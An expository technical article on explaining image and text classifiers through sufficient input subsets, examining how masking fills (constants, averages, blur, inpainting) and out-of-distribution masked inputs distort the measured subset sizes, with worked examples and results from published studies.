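# How masking baselines and unfamiliar masked inputs change the measured size of sufficient input subsets

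## What a sufficient subset is and how its size is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of several classes. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, and a person can't read the reasons for a decision from the millions of numbers inside one. One way to explain a single decision is to find a sufficient subset, a small part of the input, such as a few words or scattered pixels, on which the network still gives the same answer after everything else is removed. The subset's size matters because a network that gives the same answer from five per cent of a picture's pixels, as some image classifiers appear to, is probably using something other than what a person sees in the picture. Measuring that size requires removing the rest of the input, but a trained network has no built-in way to process an input with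 parts missing.

### Sufficient, and minimal in three senses

Let f(x) be the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the input x belongs to the class in question. The input has p features, which may be pixels, words or the letters of a DNA sequence. The classifier assigns x to the class when f(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold such as 0.7. Let S be a set of features to keep. The mask records which features are in S, and the fill, which much of the literature calls the "baseline", is the values put in the positions outside S. The masked input x_S has its original values on S and the fill everywhere else, and S is a sufficient subset if f(x_S) ≥ τ. Carter, Mueller and colleagues gave this definition and a search procedure in *What made you do this?* (2019), which had circulated as a preprint since 2018.

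The whole input is always sufficient, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) points out, so the subsets of interest are the minimal ones, and "minimal" has at least three meanings. S is 1-minimal if removing any single feature lowers the confidence below τ. This term comes from *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000), which is about shrinking inputs that make a program crash. S is subset-minimal if no proper subset of S is sufficient, however many features it leaves out. S is cardinally minimal if no sufficient subset of the input has fewer features. The last two terms come from *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

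A subset can meet one of these definitions of minimality without meeting a stricter one. Suppose a rule answers yes if feature 1 is on, or if features 2 and 3 are both on, and masked features are filled with "off". On an input with all three on, {2, 3} is subset-minimal, but {1} is smaller. A subset can also be 1-minimal without being subset-minimal. Suppose a sentiment classifier rates "great, not bad" as positive. Without "great", the rest is too lukewarm to reach τ. Removing only "not" or only "bad" also fails, because the other word then lowers the confidence below τ. No single word can be removed, although "great" alone would reach τ.

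The second example works only because adding a feature to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. If that never happened, every 1-minimal subset would also be subset-minimal. Some methods assume it never happens, including *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, but this assumption is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues prove, for a version of the definition that draws the removed features at random, that removing features one at a time does not always end at a subset-minimal set. Checking every proper subset of S is infeasible unless S is tiny, because there are 2^|S| − 1 of them, about a million for 20 features and about 10^30 for 100. Most practical methods therefore use 1-minimality or a weaker condition. The measured size is the size of the subset that a given procedure returned, and a smaller sufficient subset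 may well exist.

### The Sufficient Input Subsets procedure

The procedure of Carter and colleagues needs only the ability to run the classifier on inputs of one's choosing. It has three steps.

1. Backward selection. Starting from the full input, mask each remaining feature on its own and run the classifier. Make permanent the removal that leaves the confidence highest, and put that feature on top of a stack. Repeat until nothing remains.
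2. Adding back. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features from the top of the stack, so that the last one removed returns first. Stop as soon as f(x_S) ≥ τ. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
3. Repetition. Mask that subset for good and return to backward selection with the features that are left. Stop when those features together no longer reach τ.

The procedure returns a collection of sufficient subsets that share no features. The documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the procedure, gives a small example. Here f is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of the squares), the input is (0.1, 10, 5), masked features are set to zero and τ is 1. Backward selection removes 0.1 first, because masking it reduces f the least, then 5, then 10. Features are then added back, starting with 10. This gives a length of 10, which is above τ, so the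 first sufficient subset is {10}. With 10 masked, the input (0.1, 0, 5) still has a length of about 5, and a second round returns {5}. The remaining feature, 0.1, gives a length below τ, so the procedure stops with two subsets of size one.

Small changes to the set-up affect these sizes. If τ is raised to 10.5, 10 no longer suffices alone and the procedure must also restore 5, which doubles the measured size from one to two. If τ stays at 1 but the fill is 2 in every position, the fully masked input already has a length of about 3.5. It passes before any features are added back, so the procedure has none to report.

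Carter and colleagues intend that last outcome. If the fill alone reaches τ, the decision is a sort of default that the model would probably also reach on many other inputs, and it is hard to say what in this particular x is responsible. When sizes are averaged over a dataset, though, changing the fill may change which inputs are included.

Backward selection continues until every feature is masked, rather than stopping when the confidence first drops below τ, because the confidence can recover. A real network showed this "great, not bad" effect on a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its confidence fell to the threshold of 0.7 while many pixels were still in place, then rose back above it as more pixels were masked. Stopping early would have returned a much larger subset than the full sweep found, with nearly the same confidence (0.700 and 0.704).

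The procedure guarantees two things. First, every subset S it returns is 1-minimal, and is the smallest sufficient set among those backward selection passed through on the way to it. When only the features of S were left, backward selection tried removing each one and chose the removal that left the confidence highest. That removal must have brought the confidence below τ, because otherwise the procedure would have stopped adding features back before it reached S. Every other removal must therefore have brought it below τ too. Second, masking the whole collection of returned subsets at once brings the confidence below τ (unless the collection covers the entire input), so no sufficient evidence lies entirely outside it.

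Neither proposition guarantees that a returned subset is the smallest possible, or even subset-minimal. Backward selection follows a single path through the 2^p possible subsets, and an early removal that barely lowers the classifier's score may rule out a much smaller sufficient subset. Because the returned subset is always sufficient, a poor search can only make the measured size too large for a fixed classifier, fill and threshold. The error introduced by the choice of fill has no known direction.

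### Why the size matters

Work in this area almost always prefers small explanations, which are easier for people to check. Carter and colleagues trained two networks to predict how highly beer reviewers rated the aroma, and grouped the sufficient subsets by similarity. Some of the first network's subsets were "delicious" and "very nice", which are general praise and have little to do with smell. The second network more often relied on combinations such as "complex aroma". The first network's reliance on general praise is easy to see in a two-word subset, but it would be much harder to find among a hundred highlighted words.

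Size also determines whether exhaustive search is feasible. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is computationally hard in general, but one can always try every subset of one feature, then of two, and so on. A review of 200 words has about 1.3 million subsets of three words, which is few enough to search, but about 22 quadrillion subsets of ten. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, therefore treat explanation size as a parameter of the problem. For models such as decision trees and lists of rules, some searches that appear intractable in general become manageable when the explanation is known to be small. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) suggests that explanations "might reasonably be expected to be very small in practice". Measured sizes are the natural evidence for that expectation, but a size that is small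 under only one fill is weak support.

### Removing a feature from a network that needs all of them

A network for images of 28 by 28 pixels needs all 784 pixel values, so a pixel cannot simply be left out. No value means "missing" either, since zero is a black pixel, and in a handwritten digit a black pixel is background, which is information. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes a classifier f, which takes a complete input, from the function needed to make statements about a subset S, F(x, S), whose output does not depend on the values outside S. The classifier determines F only when S is the whole input. For every other S, whoever is explaining the classifier has to choose a convention for handling the removed features. Among the 26 explanation methods the paper surveys, some set removed features to zero or another default value, some blur them, some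 sample them from a generative model or from the data, and some train the network to handle missing features. By the paper's criterion, blurring does not fully remove features, because a blurred region still depends on the original pixels.

Carter and colleagues used the average value of each feature in most of their experiments. The seqgra documentation advises users to check, whatever fill they choose, that the classifier's output on the fully masked input is uninformative. This check is sensible, but it tests only one of the thousands of inputs that backward selection visits. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) consider a neutral value hard to define for pixels, so in *DD-CAM* they mask units in a late layer of the network, where zero plausibly means that a unit is inactive. Their method therefore counts internal units, which doesn't measure how much of the picture was needed.

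The measured size of a sufficient subset depends on at least five choices, including the fill, the model and the masks. The model may be the original network or one trained further on masked inputs. A feature may be a pixel, a square patch or a word, and the kept features may form a compact region or be scattered.

The threshold varies between studies. Carter and colleagues used 0.7 for digits and 0.85 for beer aroma, and for DNA they used the level that only the top tenth of predictions exceeded. *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) sets no threshold and requires only that the top class stay the same. A class with a confidence of 0.7 must be the top class, so the smallest subset under this rule can never be larger than under τ = 0.7, and with a thousand classes it could be much smaller. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry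 of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), which applies the same idea to the written reasoning steps of language models, distinguishes keeping the same answer from the stricter requirement of keeping nearly the same probabilities over all answers.

The remaining choice is the search method, which tends to depend on how much computation is needed. One full sweep of backward selection takes about 308,000 runs of the classifier on a 28-by-28 image and would take about 1.26 billion on a 224-by-224 photograph. Kawano and colleagues therefore split the remaining pixels into groups, usually 16, remove the group that changes the confidence least, and stop when that removal changes the predicted class. This takes far fewer runs, but single pixels may still be removable at the end, and stopping early causes the same problem as with the handwritten 9. The measured sizes would therefore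 tend to be too large, though this probably matters less for counting distinct subsets, which was their aim.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines data as in-distribution when inputs and labels follow the same joint probability distribution as in training, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. The inputs may change while their correct labels stay the same, as when a network trained on dogs on grass is given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Masked inputs resemble this case, although a picture that is 95 per cent grey may not have a correct label. For explanations, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a simpler test, which counts an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from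 the training data distribution. By that test, nearly every masked input is out-of-distribution for an ordinary network.

In their clearest example, the language model BERT is trained to rate the sentiment of single dictionary words, and a rating is then explained by replacing the word with BERT's special mask symbol. Every masked input is then the same lone symbol, which never occurred in the sentiment training, so the model's confidence for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings rather than on sentiment data. If that confidence is above τ, the procedure reports nothing, and if it is below, the measured size is one. Training with a different random seed could change which result occurs.

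Masking with a conventional symbol for missing data does not by itself ensure that masked inputs resemble the training data. Geneticists write N for a base they could not read, and Carter and colleagues used the standard encoding of N to mask bases in the inputs to their DNA networks. But they had also filtered out every sequence that contained an N, so the networks had presumably never been trained on one.

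Hase and colleagues accept that, for one trained model, the confidence clearly changed because features were replaced. The measured size is therefore a true statement about that network with that fill. They object that people read it as a statement about what the network learned from its data, when on unfamiliar inputs it partly reflects accidents of initialisation. That seems right, and it matters especially for size. Backward selection starts at the original input and ends at pure fill, so a smaller subset means the decisive comparison with τ is made on an input closer to pure fill. The subset comes out too small if the network is overconfident in the class on such inputs, and too large if the fill itself counts as evidence for another class, because the kept features then have to outweigh it.

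## Replacing removed features with a constant: black, grey or the average

The simplest fill is a constant, a value fixed in advance for every position, whatever the input. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReX, which searches pictures for small sufficient subsets and by default replaces the removed pixels with 0. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the subsets it found averaged about 3 per cent of the picture for one network and 17 per cent for another. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same tool, usually also with 0. The constant's effect on such percentages is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand.

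### What a kept feature adds

Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum, s(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_px_p, and chooses the class when s(x) is at least t. After masking, the kept features contribute w_i x_i and the removed ones contribute w_i z_i, where z is the fill:

s(x_S) = Σ_{i in S} w_i x_i + Σ_{i not in S} w_i z_i

Adding and subtracting w_i z_i for each kept feature turns this into

s(x_S) = s(z) + Σ_{i in S} w_i(x_i − z_i)

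The fully masked input therefore scores s(z), and restoring feature i adds w_i(x_i − z_i). A subset is sufficient when its additions sum to at least the gap t − s(z), so the smallest one can be built by restoring the features with the largest additions first. Carter and colleagues show that backward selection finds this subset for any weighted sum, even if an increasing function then converts the sum into a probability. The fill changes both the gap and the amount each feature adds.

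Take weights (3, 2, 2, 1), the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and t = 5. The full input scores 8.

| Fill in every position | Score of the fill alone | Gap to 5 | Added by features 1 to 4 | Smallest subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | 13 | 6, 4, 4, 2 | 3 features |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 features |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 feature |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | none | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | none |

Every row uses the same model, input and threshold. When the fill value is below −2, all four features are necessary. From 0.625 upwards, the fill alone is enough to reach the threshold of 5, so Carter and colleagues' procedure returns nothing, while under Chockler and colleagues' definition the explanation is the empty set. A study that counts empty sets as zeros will therefore report a smaller mean size than one that leaves those inputs out.

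In the first formula, the fill affects a given subset's score only through the sum over the removed positions. A fill that raises this sum can let smaller subsets reach the threshold, while one that lowers it means the kept features must contribute more.

### Features that already equal the fill

When a feature's value x_i equals its baseline value z_i, restoring it in a linear model adds w_i × 0, however large the weight. The feature also has no effect in a nonlinear model, because masking it leaves the input unchanged. The confidence therefore can't change, and a 1-minimal subset can never contain the feature, even though the network receives its true value in every masked input.

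If the fill in the four-feature example is 1 in the first position and 0 in the others, the fill alone scores 3, and adding feature 2 is enough to reach 5. The measured size is one, although three of the five points come from feature 1, which the procedure never selects.

Handwritten digits with a black fill are an extreme case of this. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) points out that setting a background pixel to zero in an MNIST image has no effect, because the background is already black. About four fifths of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so a sufficient subset of 40 stroke pixels comes with some 630 background pixels at their correct values, and only the remaining hundred or so are wrong. Part of what distinguishes a 4 from a 9 is the gap at the top of the 4, and a black fill supplies that gap even if the subset includes none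 of its pixels. Filling with the average image helps in the middle, where the average is grey, but not near the edges, where almost every training image is black and so the average is too.

An extreme example of the effect is a classifier that accepts only one exact pattern of 100 white and 684 black pixels (a special case of an example that Carter and colleagues analyse). For that pattern, the smallest sufficient subset has 100 pixels with a black fill, 684 with a white fill and 784 with a mid-grey fill. Real networks tolerate far more variation, so the spread should be much smaller for them. But the black-fill count includes only white pixels, regardless of how the classifier uses the black ones.

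Black can also be part of the object. *Using Shapley interactions* describes a small colour photograph of a skunk in which replacing either of two pixels with the fill changed the network's answer to "mouse", probably because a single black pixel served as an eye. A black fill would leave that pixel unchanged, so it would never be counted.

Researchers met the same problem earlier in attribution methods, which give each feature an importance score instead of selecting a subset. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied it for integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the fill to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. The importance of feature i is

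(x_i − z_i) × (average slope of f with respect to feature i, on the straight line from z to x)

For a weighted sum the slope is always w_i, so the importance is w_i(x_i − z_i), the same amount that a kept feature adds above. With a black fill, the method gives black pixels zero importance even where they make up the object, and a fill of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour. In a medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the fill is zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets an importance of zero for that value, even though it would be fatal.

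They also tried alternatives on Inception V4, an image network trained on ImageNet. Giving each pixel the allowed value farthest from its own removes the blind spot, where a pixel gets zero importance because it matches the fill, but the resulting fill contains a lot of information about the original picture. Random noise can land close to the true value by chance, which is a reason to average over many draws. They took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels that each version ranked highest and recorded how fast the score of the true class fell. Fills drawn from uniform noise or from training images did well. A blurred fill also did well, especially when the test itself removed pixels by blurring them, so a fill's result seems to depend partly on how closely it matches the one used in the test. They reached no conclusion about which fill is best. The study ranks pixels and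 gives no subset sizes, but the blind spot would affect those too, because the size would leave out pixels that match the fill.

### Zero, mean and sampled values

Carter and colleagues preferred the average to zero partly because of a test on their beer-aroma network. They picked a random word from a random training review and replaced it either with the average embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word in the network) or with another word, sampled by frequency. Over 10,000 repetitions, the mean change in the prediction was −0.00070 with the average embedding (standard deviation 0.013) and −0.00074 with sampled words (standard deviation 0.018). Replacing the word with a vector of zeros or the embedding of the padding symbol, or deleting it, changed predictions more. They took this as a sign that the network treats those replacements as information. They chose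 the average embedding over sampling because sampling is slow and gives different results on each run.

For a weighted sum, mean and sampled fills are guaranteed to agree, since the average of w_i(x_i − z_i) over random z_i equals its value at the average z_i. The agreement also roughly held for a neural network, where it isn't guaranteed. But this is weak evidence about subset sizes, because the test masks one word, whereas the median sufficient subset in the aroma reviews was 3.9 per cent of the text, which leaves about 96 per cent masked. A randomly chosen word also tends to be unimportant. Masking a word outside the sufficient subsets typically changed the prediction by 0.000015, compared with 0.011 for a word inside one.

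Two fills can have the same average effect and still give different sizes, because size depends on crossing a threshold. In the four-feature example, filling every position with the average, 0.5, gives a size of one. Filling each position with 0 or 1 at random gives 16 equally likely fills. Seven of these give a size of one, two give a size of two, and the other seven reach the threshold with no features kept.

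The average has one advantage when features are categories. Carter and colleagues' DNA networks receive each base as a single 1 and three 0s, and masking replaces all four values with 0.25. No real base has those values, so none can be left out of the subset because it matches the fill.

For images, "average" can mean the average over the training data or the average colour of the removed patch, which is the default in LIME, a widely used explanation method. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring removed patches and found that the patch's own average hid less from the network than any single colour, whether black, white or pink. The difference grew as the patches became smaller and more uniform. *LIMEtree* (2020) shows why with a photograph of a husky, in which patches of snow replaced by their own average colour become an off-white mosaic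 that still looks like snow. Switching to black changed the prediction drastically and reversed the order of the two most important patches. If a network relies on the snow, it can keep its prediction after the snow has supposedly been removed using the patch average, so the measured size comes out too small.

### What has been measured on real networks

No published experiment seems to recompute the sizes of sufficient subsets on one fixed network with several constants. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) lists sizes for different kinds of masking, but trains the network under each kind, so both the network and the fill change.

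Kawano and colleagues came closest to comparing subset sizes across fills. They recomputed sufficient subsets for one network, ResNet-101, on ImageNet images with average, white, black and random fills. They grouped the images by how many separate subsets each had and reported the network's accuracy in each group, but not the sizes of the subsets. For images with a single subset, accuracy was 53.8 per cent with the average fill and between 59.5 and 62 per cent with the other three.

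These figures suggest that the average fill gave smaller subsets than white did, though they don't show how much smaller. The network's overall accuracy is measured on unmasked images, so it is the same for every fill. Yet accuracy was lower under the average fill than under white in eight of the ten groups. For the overall accuracy to match, the average fill almost certainly put more images into the groups with many subsets, where accuracy is highest. An image's subsets share no pixels, so ten of them can cover at most a tenth of the image each on average.

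*3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared how three fills affect the location of explanations for one network, which separates brain scans of stroke patients from those of healthy people. With a fill of 0, the explanations lay close to the damaged tissue. With patches from a healthy scan, they lay in a different part of the brain. The mean intensity across stroke patients produced nothing interpretable. One possible reason, which the paper did not test, is that the network already classifies an average of stroke scans as a stroke, so hardly anything needs to be kept. The paper presents this as a small demonstration and reports no sizes, but it's a useful warning against assuming that the average is neutral.

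Comparisons between networks usually use the same constant for every network. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 image networks, always with a fill of 0, and found average set sizes from 5 to 25 per cent of the picture. They suggest that the very small sets may indicate overfitting, but accept that networks may differ in which fills they are sensitive to. Some of the fivefold range could therefore reflect how each network reacts to a fill of 0. The fill's colour may also differ between networks, because ReX inserts the 0 after each network's preprocessing. Where preprocessing subtracts the average colour, a 0 inserted afterwards is that average, so different studies can call the same fill "zero" or "mean".

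### When the size is too small and when it is too large

To call a size wrong, we need some idea of the right one. For a weighted sum, the average over the data is a reasonable standard because its score equals the average score of all inputs, which is a sensible guess when nothing is known about the input at hand. If the four features in the example average 0, the right size is two, so a fill of 0.5 makes the size too small and a fill of −1 makes it too large. This reasoning can fail for neural networks, because their output for an average input can be far from their average output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes the related point that patches which look empty to people carry information for a network.

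A constant fill makes the measured subsets too small when the filled positions provide evidence for the class. The fill alone may already score close to the threshold, or it may match the input in places that matter, as a black fill matches the black gap in the 4. The subsets come out too large when the fill counts against the class or favours a rival. Both errors can occur in the same network. For example, if the rule requires only that the top class stay the same, the class the network assigns to a plain grey image needs no pixels under a grey fill, while every other class needs enough pixels to outweigh that class. Averaging sizes over many classes can hide errors in both directions.

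Published studies tend to favour the average over zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews studies in which zero gave unreliable attributions and average images or average colours did better. One of those studies concluded that the choice has to suit the task and the field. The preference for the average is consistent with Carter and colleagues' experience with text, although they did not compare subset sizes with different replacement values.

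Some researchers choose the fill by optimisation. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) describes the best choice as an open problem and adjusts the fill to make its explanations more concise. That may be reasonable for describing a network by a small number of concepts. It would be a poor way to find out how few features a network needs, because the search would favour whichever fill itself contributes most to the network's output. In the four-feature example, it would choose a fill between 0.4 and 0.625 and report a single feature.

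A reported size would be easier to interpret alongside the network's confidence when every feature is set to the fill value, and the number of features in the original input that already equal that value. Both are easy to compute. Repeating the measurement with a different constant would also help, since no pixel can match both black and white.

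## Filling from the rest of the image: blur, interpolation and inpainting

LIME's default fill, the average colour of each removed patch, depends on the image, but blur, interpolation and inpainting rely on it more heavily. Blur replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of the original pixels around it. Interpolation spreads the colours of nearby kept pixels into the gap. Inpainting uses a second neural network, the inpainter, trained on a large collection of photographs, to generate plausible content for the gap. All three are meant to make masked inputs look more like ordinary photographs than grey or black fills do. However, they can also preserve or restore the evidence that masking should remove, which makes sufficient subsets look too small.

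Only blur uses the removed pixels themselves. The blurred masked input can't be constructed from the subset alone, so it is generous to call such a subset sufficient. Interpolation uses only the kept pixels, and inpainting uses those plus what the inpainter learned in training.

### What a blurred region still contains

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two searches. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest is gone, which is a search for a sufficient subset. It minimises

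λ × (area kept) − f(masked input)

so it has a price λ per unit of area instead of a threshold τ, and a higher price gives a smaller region.

They usually blurred the removed regions with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which leaves coarse shapes and colours. They preferred blur because constant and noisy fills create sharp edges, which can themselves change a network's answer. In one photograph, a constant fill led the search to put sharp patterns in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. They also restricted the mask to a grid of 28 by 28 cells, penalised ragged outlines and shifted the picture randomly by a few pixels. These constraints produce smooth blobs, whose areas aren't comparable with counts of scattered pixels.

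Most of their experiments use the deletion game, and a fill that removes too little affects the two games in opposite ways. If blurred regions still support the class, more of the image must be blurred before the score collapses, so the deletion region comes out too large. Less of the image must be left intact to keep the score high, which makes the sufficient subset too small.

For a weighted sum, the formula for constant fills still applies, with the blurred picture as the fill. The blurred picture contributes its own score, and each kept pixel adds only the fine detail that blurring removed. In the earlier four-feature example, the input is uniform, so blurring doesn't change it. The fill alone scores 8, above the threshold of 5, so no features need to be kept. In a photograph, a smooth wall or a clear sky hardly changes under blur either, so its pixels will rarely enter the subset even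 if the network relies on them. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) describes the same bias in importance maps, where blurred fills favour fine detail.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly and blurred the whole of each one, again with a standard deviation of 10. The network's average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among a thousand classes. Of nine blurred examples in the paper, seven have a confidence below 0.2 and the other two have 0.87 and 0.93. The average therefore probably combines many pictures for which blurring removes most of the confidence with some that it hardly affects. Those two examples would meet a threshold of 0.7 with none of their original pixels kept.

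This complicates Fong and Vedaldi's measurements of size. They looked for the smallest box that, when blurred, suppressed the class score by 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent, and found that their method needed smaller boxes on average than its competitors. But they counted the score of the fully blurred picture as complete suppression, so if full blur lowers confidence only from 0.99 to 0.93, 99 per cent suppression still leaves it at about 0.93.

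In a second test, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. Another network, Inception-v3, had identified the species correctly in 92.3 per cent of the originals. It still did so in 26.4 per cent of the pictures after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying out, 8.9 per cent after inpainting and 4.4 per cent after filling with noise. The background may explain some of these successes, but it is the same under every fill, so it can't explain the gap of 17.5 percentage points between blur and inpainting. Blur therefore seems to leave usable evidence in at least one picture in six.

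### Sampling with and without the kept pixels

Inpainting has a justification in probability theory that blur lacks. One can treat the removed pixels as unknown and average the network's confidence over the values they might have had. There are two distributions to draw those values from:

- Conditional: F(x, S) = the average of f(kept, r), with r drawn from p(removed | kept)
- Unconditional: F(x, S) = the average of f(kept, r), with r drawn from p(removed)

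Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed the conditional version for finding small supporting regions, with an inpainter as an approximation to p(removed | kept). Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give the main argument for it. If f(x) is the true probability of the class given the whole picture, the conditional average is exactly the probability of the class given the kept pixels:

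Σ_r p(class | kept, r) × p(r | kept) = p(class | kept)

"The right size" would then mean the size of the smallest subset that makes the class at least τ probable. But real networks don't output true probabilities, and no inpainter samples exactly from p(removed | kept).

Unconditional sampling fills the masked region without using the kept pixels, in practice by pasting in the corresponding pixels of a random training photograph. Each pasted region is natural by itself, but the combined image usually is not. Blücher and colleagues found that confidence in the original class fell steeply as they pasted in more, which they attributed to the contradiction between pasted and original content. Unconditional sampling should therefore give larger subsets than conditional sampling in most cases.

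Conditional and unconditional sampling can also give different results about which pixels matter. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues discuss a husky that a network recognises only by the snow behind it. Suppose that 90 per cent of husky photographs and 20 per cent of all photographs have snow, and that the network's confidence in "husky" is 1 if there is snow and 0 if there isn't. If we keep the dog and remove the background, conditional sampling fills in snow nine times out of ten, so the average confidence is 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7 the dog is sufficient, even though the network's output doesn't depend on it. Unconditional sampling gives an average of 0.2, so the dog isn't sufficient.

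Removing the snow doesn't help much either. If a strip of snow remains, an inpainter will probably continue it across the gap, so a network that needs half the picture to be white could appear to need only the strip. Picard and colleagues point out that even removing the dog adds snow. The conditional result is a reasonable estimate of what the kept pixels imply about the rest of the scene, but it understates how much of the picture the network uses.

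Interpolation is similar to conditional sampling but takes less computation. Chang and colleagues tried filling gaps with the average of the kept pixels in a 15-by-15 window, and Blücher and colleagues used a standard algorithm from 2004 that works inwards from the edge of the gap. Both methods can extend a plain area such as snow, but neither can generate a missing part such as a beak or a wheel.

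*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) fills masked features with knockoffs to avoid what it calls over-regularisation by generative fills. A knockoff is a random substitute for a feature, built so that swapping any set of features for their knockoffs leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged. In principle, this keeps masked inputs within the training distribution. However, knockoffs are normally computed from the complete input, so, as with blur, the fill may carry information about the pixels it replaces.

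### How an inpainter restores what was removed

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show that the effect in the husky thought experiment also occurs with a photograph of three rose hips. Their method adds the inpainter LaMa to LIME, which divides a picture into patches and masks some of them. The masked patch covered the rose hips but missed a few pixels at their edges. LaMa rebuilt all three from those pixels, and the classifier remained confident. When they widened the mask in all directions, which hid the edges, LaMa painted background instead, and the confidence dropped sharply. A search for sufficient subsets would accept those few edge pixels as sufficient for the whole fruit.

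Searches for sufficient subsets are especially prone to unrealistic fills because they remove most of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen segmented birds in ImageNet photographs and tested DeepFill-v1, the inpainter that Chang and colleagues had also used. When it filled in the bird, the results looked realistic, but when it filled in everything around the bird, it put feathers and beaks in the background. DeepFill had learned to fill holes in a scene rather than generate a scene around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore chose the deletion game for their own method, which avoids the problem but does not measure the size of sufficient subsets.

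In one of their photographs, a network gave a freight car a confidence of 0.832. With the car visible and much of the background greyed out, confidence was 0.003, and with the same background inpainted it was 0.898. Under the grey fill, the visible part of the image is far from sufficient and the measured sufficient subset would have to be larger, which is hard to believe when the car is in plain view. But the inpainted image also scores higher than the original, which suggests that the new background adds some evidence of its own.

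Better inpainters won't necessarily solve this. Picard and colleagues give an example using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Two attribution methods had selected very different pixels, one set apparently at random and the other in a structured pattern. The diffusion model reconstructed pictures with the same content from both sets, so both methods got the same score. With a good enough inpainter, many unrelated sets of scattered pixels may be sufficient, because the inpainter can reconstruct the picture from any of them. A subset's size then measures how well the picture can be compressed as much as how the classifier works. Shih and colleagues similarly argue that Chang and colleagues' maps reflect the pre-trained inpainter more than the classifier.

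GANMEX generates the closest realistic picture of a chosen other class and includes the classifier in the generator's training. This is suited to explaining why a picture shows an apple and not an orange. Using the generated picture to fill in removed pixels would usually make sufficient subsets too large, because every replaced pixel would count towards the other class.

Researchers have used diffusion models to fill masked regions since at least 2024, including in tissue images (*IBO*, 2024) and drone photographs of wildlife habitats (*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, 2025). Lindl and colleagues considered diffusion models in 2026 but chose LaMa because it is much faster. Even LaMa added about 8 seconds to an explanation that typically needs 1,000 masked pictures. At that rate, filling the 1.26 billion masked inputs in a full sweep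 of backward selection on a 224-by-224 photograph would take nearly four months. This is probably why researchers studying inpainting mask whole patches or learn a mask by gradient descent.

### The area that masks need under each fill

Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fills for supporting regions. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of being dropped, samples masks from those probabilities, fills the gaps and adjusts the probabilities. Its objective rewards high log-odds for the class, log f − log(1 − f), and penalises each pixel kept. They ran it on a ResNet with six fills: the average colour, blur, random noise, the local average of kept pixels and two inpainters.

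They scored the results with the "saliency metric", which draws the smallest rectangle around the selected pixels, crops the picture to it, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier:

log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(confidence on the crop)

Area is measured as a share of the picture, and lower scores are better. The crop contains no fill, so the comparison is fairer than one that uses the same fill twice. Over 50,000 photographs, the mean score was 0.836 for the average colour, 0.766 for blur, 0.728 for noise and 0.543 for the local average. The two inpainters scored 0.433 and −0.021. These scores are averages of logarithms, so the difference between two of them can be converted into a ratio. Replacing blur with the better inpainter cut the typical ratio of area to confidence by 54 per cent.

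Later studies found much smaller gains:

| Study | Method | Score with the original fill | Score with inpainting | Change in area ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | FIDO | 0.766 (blur) | −0.021 | −54% |
| Agarwal and Nguyen | Mask grown step by step | 0.089 (blur) | 0.054 | −3% |
| Agarwal and Nguyen | LIME | 0.119 (grey) | 0.116 | −0.3% |
| Lindl and colleagues | LIME | −1.625 (patch average) | −1.816 | −17% |

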